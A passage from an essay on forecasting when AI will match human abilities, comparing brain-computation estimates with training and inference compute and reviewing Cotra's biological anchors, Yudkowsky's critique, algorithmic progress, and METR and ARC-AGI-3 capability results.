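The correction didn't satisfy Myers (2010), who argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit the complexity of the software that runs on it. He added that a perfect emulator of an Intel chip doesn't come with a copy of the video game *Halo*. He also complained that Kurzweil had given no starting value for his exponential. In his view, nobody can calculate a date without knowing how much neuroscientists understand now, how much they need to understand and how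 quickly they are learning.

Myers is right that Kurzweil gave no basis for calculating a date. On complexity, Kurzweil has the stronger argument about AI, though not about neuroscience. He accepted that experience adds a great deal of information to a brain, and pointed out that an AI system can learn from experience too. Moravec had similarly observed in 1998 that the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so the brain must start out fairly regular and take its detailed form through learning. He also noted that robot programs were already getting most of their content from examples. Large language models get nearly all their content from data, and the code that defines and trains one is tiny compared with the trained network. But developers didn't find that code by reverse-engineering the brain, and a compact design can still take an enormous amount of computation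 to train.

### From running a brain to training one

Estimates of the brain's processing power concern the computing needed to run a mind that has already learned. Moravec saw that the learning itself could need far more. He expected manufacturers to train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot.

Cotra (2020) built a forecast on this distinction in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She asked when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she took the brain as proof that some amount of computation can train a general intelligence, then asked how much computation went into "training" the brain.

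The simplest answer is the computation a brain performs while growing up. Using Carlsmith's central figure, and a billion seconds (about 32 years) for the time it takes, this comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

AI developers passed this total between 2020 and 2023. Most don't publish how much computation they use, so the table relies on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Training total (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
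|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The last column depends on the estimate of the brain's processing power. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime, and training GPT-4 took a fifth of that. At the bottom, 10¹³ FLOP/s, training GPT-4 took as much computation as 2,000 lifetimes.

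GPT-4 wasn't a human-level general intelligence, so if the central figure is right, 20 lifetimes of computation weren't enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra hadn't expected one lifetime to be enough. She assumed that early AI would learn much less efficiently than a brain, and put the requirement under this hypothesis at about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. She also gave the hypothesis little weight compared with her other "biological anchors":

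| Anchor | What determines the training total | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs before maturity | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from brief examples | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with longer examples | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with examples that last years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10% |
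| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The three network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume that a transformative model will need roughly as much computing to run as a brain does, and calculate the cost of training it as

training total = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

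The second factor is the "horizon", which is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If each lasts an hour, as it might for a model learning to run experiments, training takes 3,600 times as much. The evolution anchor is far higher, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Grok 4's training total would have to double more than 47 times to reach it.

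Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of how fast training methods would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. This gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and training on short examples now seemed more likely to be enough.

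### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Cotra's approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". His main argument was that the computation needed for AI depends on what its builders know. Engineers will build AI by a different method from the one evolution used to build the brain, and their method will use resources differently, so the brain's computation needn't be close to a machine's. He compared Cotra's reasoning to predicting human-level AI for the year when computers could have 20 watts of power, because the brain runs on 20 watts.

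Yudkowsky also pointed to a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict AI is about 30 years away. In Scott Alexander's paraphrase, archived as *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky expects another biological estimate to put AI 30 years away when it is really two years away.

Platt's rule fits Cotra's forecast exactly and Moravec's 1998 forecast fairly well. It doesn't fit Moravec's earlier forecasts, which ranged from ten years to more than forty, or Cotra's revised median, which was 18 years away. Alexander paraphrases Open Philanthropy as replying that Cotra's method would have given a date of around 2050 even if applied in earlier years. If so, the 30-year gap was a coincidence. But a method with one badly wrong assumption can give the same wrong date every year.

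Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to put loose bounds on the date, though he didn't think it could pinpoint one. If training a model with as much computation as evolution used would very probably work, and developers will be able to afford that within a century, then AI is unlikely to take much longer. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against this use of the anchors, because better knowledge can only lower the computation required.

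Alexander examined the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in 2022 and returned to it four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. There he credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and with being right on most points that others disputed at the time. But he writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that current forecasts mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

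According to a passage from this retrospective quoted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computing. Her large error was in how fast training methods improve. That input represents what builders know, so the error supports Yudkowsky's main argument. His skepticism about the whole approach looks less justified, since two of her three trends held up and forecasters can measure the third. Forecasters may also adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable. If so, a better estimate of progress in training methods might only have led forecasters to make an offsetting change elsewhere in the model.

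### The falling cost of a given ability

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation developers needed in different years to reach the same level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training computation, a halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), analyzed more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

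Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every three to three and a half years for the two anchors that needed the least. Alexander puts the actual rate of progress much higher, at 200% a year, which means the requirement falls to a third each year. Over six years, that would cut it to 1/729 of its original level, compared with a quarter if it halved every three years.

At the faster rate, Cotra's 2020 requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor would have fallen to about 4 × 10²⁵ by 2025. Grok 4 used 12 times that. Cotra assumed that better methods could never reduce the requirement below about 10²⁶, but Grok 4 used five times even that amount. The world hasn't changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, or else the measured progress doesn't apply to everything transformative AI would have to do. The second explanation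 is plausible because Ho and his colleagues measured how well models predict text. Methods that improve prediction may do less to help models plan a project or notice their own mistakes.

Better methods can also bring the crossing date forward. If the requirement halves every eight months while computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 computers that start with a hundredth of the required processing power would reach the requirement in about three years instead of 11. The eight-month figure is for training a model, but the calculation applies it to running one, so it shows only how much the assumption of a fixed requirement can matter. The calculation also doesn't apply to copying the brain's workings, which don't get simpler as programming improves.

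### What a current model uses to run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce a token, it uses each of its active parameters (the adjustable numbers that take part in that step) in about one multiplication and one addition. Many models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. With 49 billion active parameters and 100 tokens a second, a model needs

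2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 100 = 9.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s

or about 10¹³. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and at the very bottom of his range. It is also well below the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil used in 2005.

A hundred tokens is about 75 words, so this model writes far faster than a person. At the speed of Zheng and Meister's fast typist, two words a second, it would need less than 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. But the calculation leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The developers of the most capable models also don't publish the models' sizes, but a model with ten times as many active parameters would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, still less than the central brain estimate.

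The figure is so low partly because a language model does only some of what a brain does. It doesn't control a body, and its parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, whereas the brain continually changes its synapses, a process for which Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per signal. Nobody knows what fraction of the brain's work the model does, which makes the comparison less informative. The same problem made image classifiers a poor guide to the visual cortex.

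### What the best models can do

To measure AI ability, the research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives this "time horizon" as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction reduced METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours.

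Software can now do some things that were once well-known examples of what it couldn't do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once argued that plentiful computing power didn't mean AI was close to improving itself, because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student could after a month of lessons. Programs now can, but his general point still stands because computing power alone didn't produce them.

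A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so it can't necessarily replace a person for that long. METR's tasks also have clear goals and answers that can be checked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work. They gave AI agents two unpublished research questions and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results.

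Software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. The trained model was the same in both runs, though they may have used different amounts of computing. Nobody could have predicted the difference in scores from the model's FLOP/s rating.

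### How much of the progress came from hardware

McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough looks wrong for any method that now works. Moravec's machine ran at about a million operations a second. At that speed, the model with 49 billion active parameters would have taken 27 hours to produce one token, even if the machine could have stored it. Training GPT-4 would have taken about 600 billion years, or 600,000 years if better methods had cut the work a millionfold. In fifty years, researchers haven't found a method that would have run well on such a computer, though one may exist.

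Moravec can also claim that the software arrived only once researchers had the hardware. Neural networks predate his forecasts, but developers could not have discovered how well large ones work without machines that could train them. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so hardware and ideas are hard to separate.

But people who said hardware wasn't enough can point to the large contribution from better methods. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, the computing used in the largest training runs rose about 1,600-fold, or nearly 11 doublings. If methods improved threefold each year, they contributed another 240-fold, or about eight doublings, for a total of about 19. Computing per dollar, which doubled every 1.7 years, accounts for only about three of these. Most of the rest came from better methods and from companies spending more on longer training runs, neither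 of which is included in a chart of how much computing $1,000 buys.
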